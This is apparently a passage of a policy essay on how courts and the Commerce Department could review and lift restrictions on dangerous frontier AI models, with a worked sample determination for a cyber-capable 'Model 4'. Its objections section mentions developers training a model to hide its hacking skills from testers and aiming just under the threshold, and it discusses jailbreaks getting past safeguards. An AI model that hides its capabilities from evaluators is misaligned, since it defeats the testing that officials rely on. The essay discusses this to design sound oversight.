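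Anthropic's draft puts an even heavier burden on officials. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators who had tested the model. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. In the earlier formula's terms, the judge would have to count *B*, the harm from a needless block, but could overlook *A*, the harm from approving a dangerous model.

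Amodei had proposed stronger government powers in June (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026), and Anthropic's experience that month may explain the change. A judge who looked at the evidence first might well have refused to take Fable 5 off the market. But the draft would also stop Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and override state laws that might have filled the gap. Only Congress could update it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, and said the draft left out some of what the company would like to see passed (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

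Courts are a better safeguard after officials have acted than before. The FRONTIER Act lets companies challenge final orders but not most provisional ones, so a company could lose a product for up to 45 days before a judge reviewed the order. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner likewise favours giving the president temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

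In all of these proposals, the developer is the only party with a clear right to ask for a review. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, would have no standing to apply, and neither would a hospital that wanted to use the model to check its software. Models with downloadable weights may have no company to apply for them. Officials could instead accept requests from anyone, as NIH did from scientists over recombinant DNA. To keep the number manageable, they could answer only requests that contain new evidence, as the FRONTIER Act already allows for repeat applications.

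### Whether safeguards can lift a restriction

Commerce let Fable 5 return after Anthropic improved its classifiers, although no published rule established that this would be enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could write such a condition into the order. A restriction could apply only to versions of a model that lack particular safeguards, or only to some users. The order would have to describe any change the developer could make to remove the danger.

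This condition suits only models that the developer hosts, because users can remove the safeguards from downloadable weights. Even for hosted models, officials need test results both with and without the safeguards, in case someone finds a universal jailbreak. Hoefer notes that CAISI has already examined models with their safeguards removed.

A developer can't escape a restriction by making its next model safer if that model inherits the restriction. Unless an order provides otherwise, the FRONTIER Act would extend it to any modified version of the restricted model, and to any later model trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal workings. The sponsors presumably wanted to stop companies from making a trivial change and selling the result under a new name. But developers often use one model to help train the next, so an order against Mythos 5 could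 automatically cover its successor before anyone had tested it. The order would then be a legal ceiling on one company's whole line of models for as long as it lasted.

### A model determination

The following decision is an attempt to apply these choices to Model 4 in the example, which scores 190 when the free tools score 170. It assumes Commerce has already published its scale and its limit of 180.

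1. *Capability.* With its safeguards off, Model 4 broke into 9 of 12 well-defended test networks without human help. It scored 190 on the Department's published scale.
2. *Evidence.* The Department's testers ran every test, and a laboratory with no financial tie to the developer repeated half of them. With the safeguards on, outside experts still obtained a working attack in 6 of 600 attempts. The Department has given the developer the full results and published a summary.
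3. *Comparison.* The best tools that anyone can download scored 170 with the same time and budget. Model 4's lead of 20 points would not justify a restriction by itself. The Department is acting because the model exceeds the limit of 180.
4. *Restriction.* The developer may supply Model 4, including modified copies of it, only to organisations that meet the published criteria for network defenders. It may continue to test and improve the model.
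5. *Ways to lift it.* The Department will end the restriction within 14 days if outside testers fail to obtain a working attack in 600 new attempts, or if freely available tools reach a score of 190. Anyone whom the restriction affects may submit evidence that either has happened.
6. *Expiry.* The restriction ends after 90 days. The Department may renew it for another 90 only if it repeats the tests and shows that the restriction still prevents harm that other tools would not cause anyway.
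7. *Later models.* This decision does not set a ceiling at 190, and officials may not use Model 4 as the standard for refusing another model. It does not cover any newly trained model, including the developer's next one. It decides nothing about biological weapons or any other danger.

The 600 attempts come from a standard calculation. If the true success rate were 0.5%, the chance of no successes in 600 independent attempts would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 0.5%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so officials should ask for testers who do the same.

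Under clause 5, the restriction would end by the time Model 5 was ready, because the free tools would score 210 by then. Clause 3 is meant to stop officials from giving one reason and acting on another. Officials who dislike the company would still need a score above 180 to restrict its model.

### Objections

Developers may cheat by training a model to hide its hacking skills from testers, or by aiming for a score of 179. Testers can make hiding harder by changing the tasks and by training a copy to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did before it released its gpt-oss weights. They can't do much about a model that really does score 179. It is hardly different from one that scores 181, but any threshold will separate some models that are nearly the same. A company might also try to trigger clause 5 by publishing the weights of an equally strong model. An American company couldn't do that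 lawfully, since that model would also exceed the limit. A foreign company could, but then restricting Model 4 would no longer prevent much.

The developer could also try to evade a narrow clause on later models by training a near-copy of Model 4 on Model 4's outputs and insisting that the decision didn't apply to it. Officials would then need a new finding, though they could reach it quickly with tests they had already built. The FRONTIER Act's approach protects better against this tactic and is the better choice for a developer that has already tried it, but as a default for all developers it gives the first decision too much weight.

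Publication could help attackers. Even from a summary, they would learn that Model 4 can break into well-defended networks and that its safeguards fail about 1% of the time, which might encourage them to keep trying. The determination therefore leaves out the tasks, the flaws and the prompts that worked. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could also black out parts of a final order to protect security, but would have to describe what was removed and justify removing it. Some risk remains, but the alternative is what happened in June, when the public learned of the danger anyway and experts had no way to check the government's reasoning.

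The most serious objection is that a restriction could expire during a crisis. If criminals were using a restricted model to attack hospitals, officials could easily justify renewing the restriction, but they would be short of time because the people who run the tests would be busy with the attack. A government shutdown could have the same effect. The FRONTIER Act handles this badly. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If officials missed the renewal date by a day, they couldn't restore the restriction under the bill until the facts had materially changed, and the bill also bars them from using any other law to restore it.

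Allowing the Secretary one 30-day extension per model would solve most of this. The Secretary would have to tell Congress which tests were unfinished and why. Congress could pass further extensions, as it did with the fentanyl class, but its members would have to vote for them.
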